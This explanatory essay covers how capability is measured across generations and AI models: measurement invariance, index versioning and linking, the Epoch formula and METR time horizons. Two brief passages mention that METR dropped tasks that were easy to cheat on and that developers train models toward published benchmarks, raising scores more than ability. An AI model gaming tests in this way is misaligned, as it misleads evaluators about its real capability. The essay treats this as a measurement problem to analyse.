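Psychologists say a test has *measurement invariance* if it relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group or period compared, such as two generations. Two people with the same ability should then have the same expected score, whichever group or period they belong to.

Suppose that a test of reasoning contains 20 questions about classification and 20 about arithmetic. An older and a younger generation take it, and the younger one has learned at school to classify things. (The scores are invented.)

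| Reasoning ability | Older generation: classification + arithmetic | Younger generation: classification + arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 + 6 = 12 | 11 + 6 = 17 |
| Average | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 + 10 = 25 |
| High | 14 + 14 = 28 | 19 + 14 = 33 |

The test ranks people perfectly within each generation, but younger people score five points higher than older people of the same ability. An older person with slightly above-average ability might score 23 and appear less able than a younger person of average ability, who scores 25. Even if everyone has average ability, the average score rises by 25% from one generation to the next.

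Researchers can't observe the underlying ability directly, but they can check whether scores change in the way invariance implies. Suppose each extra point of ability adds 0.8 points to a person's score on Similarities and 0.7 to their score on arithmetic. If ability alone rises by 10 points, the scores should rise by 8 and 7. To explain the gain of 25 points on Similarities, ability would have to rise by about 31 points, which should also have raised arithmetic scores by about 22, but arithmetic scores hardly rose.

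A better model might include several abilities, such as verbal and spatial reasoning, each rising at its own rate. But scores on the parts that depend on the same ability should still move together.

### Five tests, two generations each

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) checked this prediction by reanalysing results from five sets of tests. In each case, an earlier and a later group had taken the same tests, between about 10 and 60 years apart. The groups were Dutch adults, Dutch high-school students, young Dutch children, Danish men called up for military service and Estonian schoolchildren.

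They used a method called multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which works roughly as follows.

1. The researcher specifies which underlying abilities each part of the test should depend on, and uses the correlations between the parts to estimate how strongly it does.
2. The researcher requires these relationships to be equally strong in both generations, and checks whether the model still fits the data.
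3. The researcher then also requires people with equal ability to have the same expected score on every part, whichever generation they belong to. The generations may still differ in their average abilities.
4. If the model now fits much worse, a change in those abilities can't fully explain the change in scores.

Measurement invariance failed for all five sets of tests. The main problem usually came at the third step, as in the invented example. Some parts of a test had become easier or harder for people of the same estimated ability.

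Later evidence mostly agrees. *To g or Not to g?* found that gains on each part of the WISC were not closely related to how strongly that part depended on the general factor that mental tests share. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis of more than 3,000 changes in scores between 1909 and 2025, found that trends varied by ability, from a loss of about 1 point a decade to a gain of 3. It concludes that limited measurement invariance restricts what researchers can infer from these trends.

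Because invariance fails, researchers cannot read a gain of 15 IQ points as a gain of 15 points in ability. The underlying abilities may still have risen while some parts of the tests also became easier for other reasons. Nor does the failure show that most of the gain was an illusion, since a study with thousands of participants can detect quite small departures from invariance. To estimate the real change, a researcher has to find parts of the test that still work in the same way, or make further assumptions about the parts that don't.

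It is safer to say that later generations became more skilled at answering these questions. Pietschnig and Voracek's data show gains on fluid, spatial and crystallized tests, so the average person of 2000 does better than the average person of 1900 in all three of these broad categories. But the tests had no questions about handling horses or repairing tools, and Flynn suspects that earlier generations may have had better memories. If people in 1900 had chosen the goals, the result could have been different.

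### Linking tests for different ages

Schools have a similar problem when they measure how much children learn. A 12-year-old would find a test for 8-year-olds too easy, so the two age groups take different tests. Test makers link the tests by including some of the same questions in both, or by giving both tests to some of the same children. They then put all the scores on one scale, a process called vertical scaling.

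Whether the gap between the strongest and weakest pupils seems to grow or shrink as they get older can depend on the method used to measure ability. An older method, developed by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, assumes that ability follows a bell curve at each age. On some widely used American tests, it made the spread of ability appear to grow with age. Item response theory, which infers ability from patterns of right and wrong answers, sometimes made the spread appear to shrink.

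Both results can be consistent with the same answers. Suppose that one scale gives a weaker and a stronger pupil the scores below, and that a second scale uses 100 times the logarithm of each score, rounded to a whole number. (The scores are invented, and real methods are more complicated than this.)

| | Weaker pupil | Stronger pupil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scale, age 8 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
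| First scale, age 12 | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Second scale, age 8 | 130 | 160 | 30 |
| Second scale, age 12 | 170 | 195 | 25 |

The order of the four scores is the same on both scales. But the gap doubles on the first and shrinks on the second, so a government that wanted to know whether schools reduce inequality could get either answer. If only the order has meaning, neither answer is better. More data from the same tests might not help, because the disagreement comes from assumptions about how far apart the scores are.

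The content of mathematics also changes with age. Young children mostly learn counting and simple sums, and a few years later they learn fractions and algebra. It isn't obvious how many points of "mathematical ability" learning algebra is worth compared with learning to add.

### From people to machines

If evaluators replace an AI benchmark whenever models master it, the typical score may stay level while the models improve, much as the average IQ stays at 100. As with IQ tests, evaluators can measure the improvement by running some of the same models on both the old and new versions. They need similar overlap to put many different benchmarks on one scale, and they face the same uncertainty about whether equal gaps in score reflect equal gaps in ability.

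AI developers also train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Schools did something similar for IQ tests, but more slowly and less deliberately. Such training can raise scores more than it raises the underlying ability, and a strong general factor among today's models would not rule this out. Among people, the general factor is strong within each generation, yet scores on the Similarities and arithmetic subtests rose at very different rates. Flynn concludes that abilities can be correlated across individuals and still change separately over time.

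Researchers can't give a modern test to a schoolchild from 1900, but they can run a language model from 2020 on questions written this week, as long as its developer has kept it and allows access.

In other ways the comparison is harder for machines. Human brains at birth have probably changed little since 1900, but two models released a year apart may differ in size, design and training data. A test is therefore less likely to measure the same thing in both. Models also have no natural population from which to draw a representative sample. The "average model" depends on what companies choose to release, so setting its score at 100 would mean little.

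Evidence from outside the tests also differs between the two cases. The main reason to doubt that people in 1900 were severely impaired is that they coped well with ordinary life. But GPT-3 could not do much of the work that people now give its successors. If a test lacked measurement invariance between GPT-3 and a current model, we would have reason to doubt the size of the improvement, but little reason to doubt that there was one.

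## Composite indexes of AI capability

AI tests often stop being useful within months because new systems answer nearly every question correctly, whereas intelligence tests for people can go a decade or more between revisions. Two widely used indexes try to track AI progress despite this by combining many tests into one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages current tests and replaces them as models and their uses change. The Epoch Capabilities Index keeps many old tests and uses a statistical model to put them on the same scale as new ones.

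### Why AI tests wear out

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the leading systems score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. For example, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 tied on version 1 of the ARC-AGI puzzles but scored far apart on version 3. A 2026 study of 60 benchmarks found that nearly half were saturated. Errors in a benchmark's official answers can lower its ceiling below 100%. If 6 of the official answers to a 200-question test are wrong, a system that always answers correctly will score 97%.

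For years, benchmark makers generally wrote short, text-only questions that were easy to grade and that human experts could answer better than AI systems. Epoch AI calls this recipe obsolete. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that lasted unusually long but is now clearly saturated. Epoch AI suggests changing one feature at a time, for instance by using images or longer tasks, though such tests take more time and money to make.

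Saturation is a good reason to stop using a test, but not to conclude, as critics of AI often do, that the task never required intelligence. Suppose critics list ten tasks that require intelligence, machines master two more of them each year, and the critics remove each task once machines have mastered it. After four years, machines can do eight of the original ten tasks but still score 0% on the current list.

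A chess program can play chess, which is one of the goals a system might achieve, though the critics may be right to infer less from its victory than from a person's.

When a publisher drops a saturated test from an index, the goal it tested gets a weight of zero. This has much the same effect on the score as deciding that intelligence doesn't require the ability to achieve that goal, though the publisher makes no such claim.

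### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, launched its Intelligence Index in January 2024. The index is a weighted average of scores on about ten tests. Artificial Analysis calls it a more useful summary for comparing language models than any other existing metric, but acknowledges that it may not suit every purpose.

The company revises the index often. Version 2.1 lasted one day in August 2025, and September 2026 brought four revisions. Announcing the first of those four, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back earlier updates to keep the index stable during several major model launches, but that models were now improving too quickly to wait.

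In January 2026, version 4.0 replaced three tests: a broad multiple-choice exam, a mathematics contest and a set of programming puzzles. VentureBeat notes that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. The new tests covered professional work, research-level physics, and knowledge combined with the ability to avoid making things up. Scores fell sharply. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 73 on the previous version, and The Decoder reports that it led the new one with 50.

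The best published score rose and fell as follows.

| Date | Version | Top model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 3.0 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 73 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 50 |
| Early June 2026 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

Comparing only the first and last rows falsely suggests that the best AI models got 15 points worse in less than a year. The blogger datamager ran into the same problem when trying to find out how much models had improved since January 2025. The index's top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 by then.

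A change of version doesn't lower every score equally. Version 4.1, in June 2026, gave more weight to tests of multi-step tasks. It also dropped a test of following instructions because, according to Artificial Analysis, the leading models all did too well on it. The version 4.0 scores below come from a copy in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, dated nine days before the change.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
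|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −11 |

Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4 points to 10 in just over a week, though neither model had changed. The order of models can also change, as when Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 by 73 to 70 on version 3.0 of the index but trailed it by 48 to 49 on version 4.0.

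The choice of grader also has some effect on the scores. Language models mark many of the answers, and in August 2026 the company replaced three of these graders with a newer model and updated one of the tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Artificial Analysis reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. That change is small for most purposes but larger than the gap between the top two models in the table above.

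### Linking versions, as in a price index

Statistics offices have a similar problem when they measure inflation. They track the price of a basket of goods, and occasionally have to replace a product people have stopped buying, such as a DVD player, with a new one, such as a streaming subscription. If they compared the old basket's price with the new one's, the switch would look like a change in the cost of living. So they price both baskets in the same month and count only the price changes within each basket.

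Evaluators can link versions of an AI index in the same way, using models scored on both. On version 4.0, the best score rose 11 points, from GPT-5.2's 50 to Opus 4.8's 61. Opus 4.8 scored 56 on version 4.1, and Opus 5 reached 63 on the slightly revised version in August, a further gain of 7. The gains total 18 points, while the published top score fell from 73 to 63 over the same period.

The sum is only rough, because a point on one version isn't equivalent to a point on another. Suppose nobody had run GPT-5.2 on version 4.1 and an evaluator had to estimate its score. If it lost 5 points, as Opus 4.8 did, it would score 45, and Opus 4.8 would still lead it by 11. If it lost 11 points, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, it would score 39, and the lead would be 17. The estimate of progress therefore depends on which model the evaluator uses to link the versions. Using many models is safer, particularly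 if they resemble the ones whose scores are missing.

Price indexes share the weakness of depending on their weights. If food prices rise quickly and electronics prices fall, a basket with more food will show more inflation. But a statistics office can base its weights on what households spend. Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to four categories of test, which is simple but doesn't reflect any measured pattern of use.

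datamager built an alternative by adapting the method behind the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Like the school tests for different ages, the SAT repeats a few questions to anchor new scores to old ones. With AI systems, repeated questions tend to leak into training data. datamager therefore used models as the anchors, since a stored model doesn't change. The scale gives OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, a score of 1,200. GPT-5 scores 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,900.

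In datamager's replay of four versions of the Artificial Analysis index, adding new tests did not change the old scores, because the design freezes each score once it is published. Measuring the same models again with a new set of tests was a better check, and the results stayed within about 1%. Freezing keeps the history stable, but it also preserves any early score that later evidence shows to be wrong.

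datamager also estimated when each test would saturate. GPQA already had, and the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1 would by about October 2026, while two others, SciCode and τ³-Banking, would last beyond 2028. Artificial Analysis had dropped or replaced all four by the end of October. If the estimates were about right, saturation wasn't the only reason for changing the basket. The company says that it wants the index to reflect how people use models today, so the goals also change as the uses do.

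### Version 5

Version 5, released in October 2026, dropped six of the ten tests that were in version 4.0 in January and replaced the other four with revised editions. Artificial Analysis is the source for the nine current tests, their weights and the leaders at launch.

| Test | What it covers | Weight | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
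| AutomationBench-AA | Office work across several apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
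| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge and avoiding false answers | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions in many fields | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Six models each lead at least one test, so no model is best on every test. Overall, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, but Astra scored higher on the physics test, with 72% to Opus 5.5's 61%. If that test had about 18% of the weight instead of 10%, and the other weights shrank in proportion, the two models would roughly tie.

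The choice of questions within a test also affects how far apart models appear. The physics test originally had 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five of their attempts. If two models can both solve those 30, and one solves 72% of the rest while the other solves 61%, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. Leaving out the easy problems makes the test better at separating the leading models, but it also widens the gap between these two from 6 points to 11.

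AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, rather than percentages. To average them with the other scores, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from each rating and divides by 2,000. Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 66%, and a lead of 100 rating points becomes a lead of 5 percentage points. If the company subtracted 1,000 and divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would become 10 percentage points. AA-Briefcase would then have twice as much influence on the gaps between models, though its official weight would still be 15%.

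### Are open models catching up?

The change of basket had its largest effect on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them was 3 points behind the overall leader on version 4.3 and is 12 points behind on version 5. Opus 5.5 leads version 5 with 58, and the best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46, although its developer had not yet released the weights when Artificial Analysis tested it.

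Part of the increase probably arose because version 5 generally spreads scores further apart. Most leading models have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 20 points more at its highest setting than at its lowest on version 4.3, and 29 more on version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference grew from 10 points to 20. A similar stretch, by a factor of 1.5 to 2, would have widened the gap between open and closed models from 3 points to about 5 or 6. The rest of the increase suggests that open-weight models are relatively weak at the tasks the company added.

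The scores on individual tests support this. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science. After weighting, these two tests account for almost 7 of the 12 points. But Kimi has the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so someone who needed only that skill would rank it first.

Another possible explanation is that developers of open-weight models train harder for published tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions some evidence of this and suggests that the usual figures may understate the gap. Version 5 is the first to give most of its weight (60%) to tests with private questions or answers. But HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science are in the public 40%, so the move to private tests doesn't explain most of the gap. Terminal-Bench-Science is new, though, so developers had little time to train for it.

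Artificial Analysis now publishes a second number, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. The company describes it as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory. Its website uses the Progress Index for most charts that span several months and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models. Using two indexes is sensible because tests that distinguish between today's best models are poor at measuring last year's.

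### Epoch's formula

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an older attempt to put different AI tests on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which researchers at Epoch AI developed with colleagues at Google DeepMind. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where:

- C is the *latent capability* of the model, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that the method infers from its scores.
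- D is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals D scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope. A high value means that a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

Each model has a single C across all benchmarks, and each benchmark has a single D and α across all models. The curve has the same form as the one used for Elo ratings, with a benchmark in place of an opponent.

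Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, both invented for this example. The paper gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65, so C − D is 0.65. Multiplying by 3 gives 1.95, and σ(1.95) is 0.88, so the formula predicts a score of 88%.

| Model | Capability | C − D | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | −0.40 | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | −0.03 | 48% |
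| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 0.65 | 88% |

The same formula describes saturation. On this benchmark, a rise in capability from 1.75 to 2.25 adds 36 points to a model's score, while a rise from 3.5 to 4.0 adds less than one.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 90% on the old test and 25% on the new one. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 3 on the new one, so they are 27 times higher on the old test. The formula implies that this ratio is the same for every model. If another model has taken only the new test and scored 50%, its odds are 1 to 1 on that test and should be 27 to 1 on the old one, which is a score of about 96%.

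With real data, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. This still leaves the scale undetermined. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave C − D, and therefore every prediction, the same. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties and doubling the slopes would not change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

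The published index uses different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 instead of about 2.6. Epoch says that a model's score is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores.

### What the 2025 paper found

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the capability of those models would have been hard to estimate.

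The capability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain was therefore close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is four or five months of progress at that rate. They came from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

Ho and colleagues point out that the formula contains no dates, so the method did not force capability to rise steadily with time. They also found that the rankings broadly matched people's experience with the models. This is good evidence that the index gets the order roughly right, but much weaker evidence about the distances between models, since few people have a clear impression of whether the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was larger than the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

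The difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is hard to estimate because, when every model scores close to zero, a wide range of difficulties fits the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues suspected that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were somewhat too high for this reason.

The index uses one number to represent a model's capability, which is an acknowledged simplification. Some of what the number misses shows up in the *residuals*, the differences between a model's actual scores and the scores that the formula predicts. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

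Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. If so, the companies were pursuing partly different goals, and a single capability score combines their success at those goals. That score still predicted results well on most benchmarks. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

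### Does the curve create the distances?

An evaluator needs an interval scale, not just a ranking, to say that progress is steady or speeding up. Critics of the Epoch index object that its intervals come from the assumed shape of the curve relating capability to benchmark scores. Benchmark scores alone don't show how much more capable a system that scores 90% is than one that scores 50%.

Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark in the first year, 90% in the second and 99% in the third. The logistic curve is one way to convert these scores into estimates of capability. Test designers have also used another S-shaped curve, derived from the normal distribution, that looks very similar on a graph.

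| Year | Score | Capability on the logistic curve | Capability on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |

For the same scores, the second year's gain is about 9% larger than the first year's on the logistic curve, but about a fifth smaller on the normal curve. Whether progress has sped up or slowed down therefore depends on which curve is used.

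The two curves differ mostly near the top and bottom of a benchmark. If the scores had been 30%, 50% and 70%, both curves would have shown two equal steps. Using many benchmarks of different difficulty helps because most models then score in the middle on at least a few. Switching to another S-shaped curve is therefore unlikely to change the broad picture of progress since GPT-4. Small changes in the pace of progress are less certain, and so are long forecasts, such as the extrapolation by Ho and colleagues to about 4.4 units in October 2028.

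A deeper problem is that the method assumes a curve of the same basic shape for every benchmark. Benchmarks can differ only in slope, which stretches the curve, and difficulty, which shifts it. But a real benchmark might contain many easy questions, a few very hard ones and nothing in between, so scores would rise quickly, stay level for a long time and then rise again. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve of any shape, the data would determine only the order of the models, and the index would be an ordinal scale.

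Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve because it is simple and because scores on many benchmarks roughly follow an S-shape over time. They describe it as an approximation and relax the assumption in an appendix. On the index's web page, Epoch makes the stronger claim that the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

Epoch also cautions that other things people care about may not be linear on this scale. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure based on how long tasks take people. Steady growth in the index therefore meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

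This defence works for the index as a summary of benchmark results. Under the index's formula, equal gains in capability multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, much as equal gains in Elo multiply a chess player's odds against a given opponent. The defence doesn't show that equal gains make equal differences to anything outside the benchmarks, and Epoch doesn't claim that they do.

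### The faster rise since 2024

The index has risen faster since 2024. Developers began training models to reason at length that year, so a real acceleration is plausible. But the benchmarks changed at about the same time, and many of the newer ones consist of difficult mathematics, programming or puzzles, where long reasoning helps most.

Epoch does not set benchmark weights by hand, but new benchmarks strongly influence the scores of new models. The best models get close to 100% on old benchmarks, so those results barely distinguish them. Their capability estimates depend mainly on harder tests that they can only partly solve.

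Suppose reasoning ability improves by 1 unit every year and factual knowledge by 0.3. If the informative tests are half reasoning and half knowledge, measured capability rises by 0.65 a year. If new tests then raise the share of reasoning to 80%, the annual rise becomes 0.86. Measured progress has sped up by about a third, though neither ability is improving faster. The Epoch method is more complicated than an average, but a change in the mixture of tests can affect it in a similar way. Such a change is also a failure of measurement invariance, because the tests no longer relate to overall capability as they did for earlier models.

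Benchmark makers can distort the trend without meaning to. They choose questions that separate current models, and developers then work to improve on those questions. The statistical method can distinguish a more capable model from an easier benchmark only by relying on the assumption about the shape of the curve.

The change of tests is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, because scores on one fixed test, version 1 of the ARC-AGI puzzles, also jumped when models began to reason at length. How much a jump in reasoning should add to a measure of *general* capability is less certain, and depends on how many of the tests require reasoning.

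### The index today

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists Humanity's Last Exam, versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, and old and new editions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch has good reason to keep the old editions, because older models may have no other results that allow comparison with current models.

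The method has changed since the 2025 paper. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version, which starts with a range of plausible values for each capability and narrows it as results come in, so the output includes a measure of uncertainty. Epoch recalculates all scores together when it adds data, so a model's score can shift even if the model hasn't been retested. The frozen scores from datamager avoid such revisions, but Epoch's approach lets new evidence correct old estimates.

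Epoch combines its own tests with results from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers may publish only the results that make their models look good. Epoch tries to limit this bias by including its own and independent results regardless of how well the models did. It acknowledges that a model trained for particular benchmarks may still score too high.

Separate scores cover mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with an overall score of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, meaning that its mathematics results are typical of a model with an overall score of 160. These scores can show that a model is unusually good in one area, but not whether AI has improved faster in mathematics than in programming. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to study long-term trends.

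Other organizations can use the same formula with a different set of benchmarks. The notes page *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic has built an internal version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Too few results connect Anthropic's private tests with the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index's developers planned at launch to let users choose their own benchmarks, so that people who disagreed with Epoch's selection could see how the results would change.

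The current list also includes METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues previously used these as an outside check on their method and found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Because time horizons now help determine the index, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that either is right.

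## Human working time and money as units of capability

A score of 150 on the Epoch index can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores on that index, but people who have never heard of a benchmark understand an hour or a dollar. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can do, measured in human working time. Money is the other obvious unit, since people pay for what AI systems do. Both units make results easier to understand, but someone still has to choose the goals, and time horizons for the same models seem to differ by a factor of 30 or more between kinds of work.

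### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. This length indicates how difficult the task is, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

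1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, and usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems.
2. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is 2 hours.
3. The model attempts each task six times, and a program usually marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
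4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people attempt a typical task. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

The curve has the same logistic shape as the one behind Elo ratings and the Epoch index. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the length of the task in minutes, then

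log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log<sub>2</sub>(t)

where *a* and *b* are numbers that METR estimates for each model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It equals zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is the value of t that makes the right side zero, which is 2<sup>a/b</sup>.

For example, METR published two points on the curve for OpenAI's GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives them as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. These imply that a is about 4.01 and b about 0.565, which determines the rest of the curve.

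| Length of task for a person | Predicted odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 25 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.36 to 1 | 26% |

GPT-5's success rate fell gradually as tasks got longer, with each doubling of a task's length dividing its odds of success by about 1.8. At 2 hours 17 minutes its chance of success was even on average, but it varied widely between tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

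METR counts only tasks that people can't easily split up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could do one each. Debugging a complicated program can be one long task, because each repair may reveal a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### The trend and the changing task set

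GPT-2, released in 2019, could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. For models released between then and 2024, the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can do measured in human working time, doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for the period since 2023, or about 7-fold growth a year. The newest figures are from November, when *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 10-fold growth a year, and a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.

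This is faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, and a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, or one working week.

The tasks changed twice in 2026, however. The first change, in January, added some tasks and corrected or removed others that were confusing or easy to cheat on. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. But the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's grew by a factor of 2.4 for one version of GPT-4 and 3.6 for the other, although none of these models had changed.

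METR (2026), in a progress report for February, described the new set as nearly saturated too. Few tasks were hard enough to separate the best models, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the result for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 4.3 months, that interval covers about 16 months of progress.

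Statistical details also matter more near saturation. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the time horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20% and those of older ones by less. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The second change came in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The lengths of these new tasks are often estimates. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra therefore isn't strictly comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though the gap is large enough that a real improvement is very likely.

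### Different work, different horizons

METR's main tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Even within this set, METR has to choose how much weight to give each task. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and METR reduces the influence of large families, so that a family of nine tasks counts about three times as much as a family of one.

In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model has a 12-hour horizon for software, a horizon two orders of magnitude shorter would be about 7 minutes. Estimates can differ even between related sets of tasks. In early 2026, estimates based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's, though they doubled at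 a similar rate.

The largest reported gap is between tests and everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam put the METR-style horizon for the best models on September 1, 2026, at 26.7 hours. By his ratios, the companies' own figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's trend.

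Naam's METR-style figures are his own estimates from scores on the Epoch index, not METR measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But the direction of the gap is plausible, since METR itself found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. The comparison suggests that a horizon measured on tidy, self-contained tasks shouldn't be used to predict success at office work. It gives weaker support to Naam's broader conclusion that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do.

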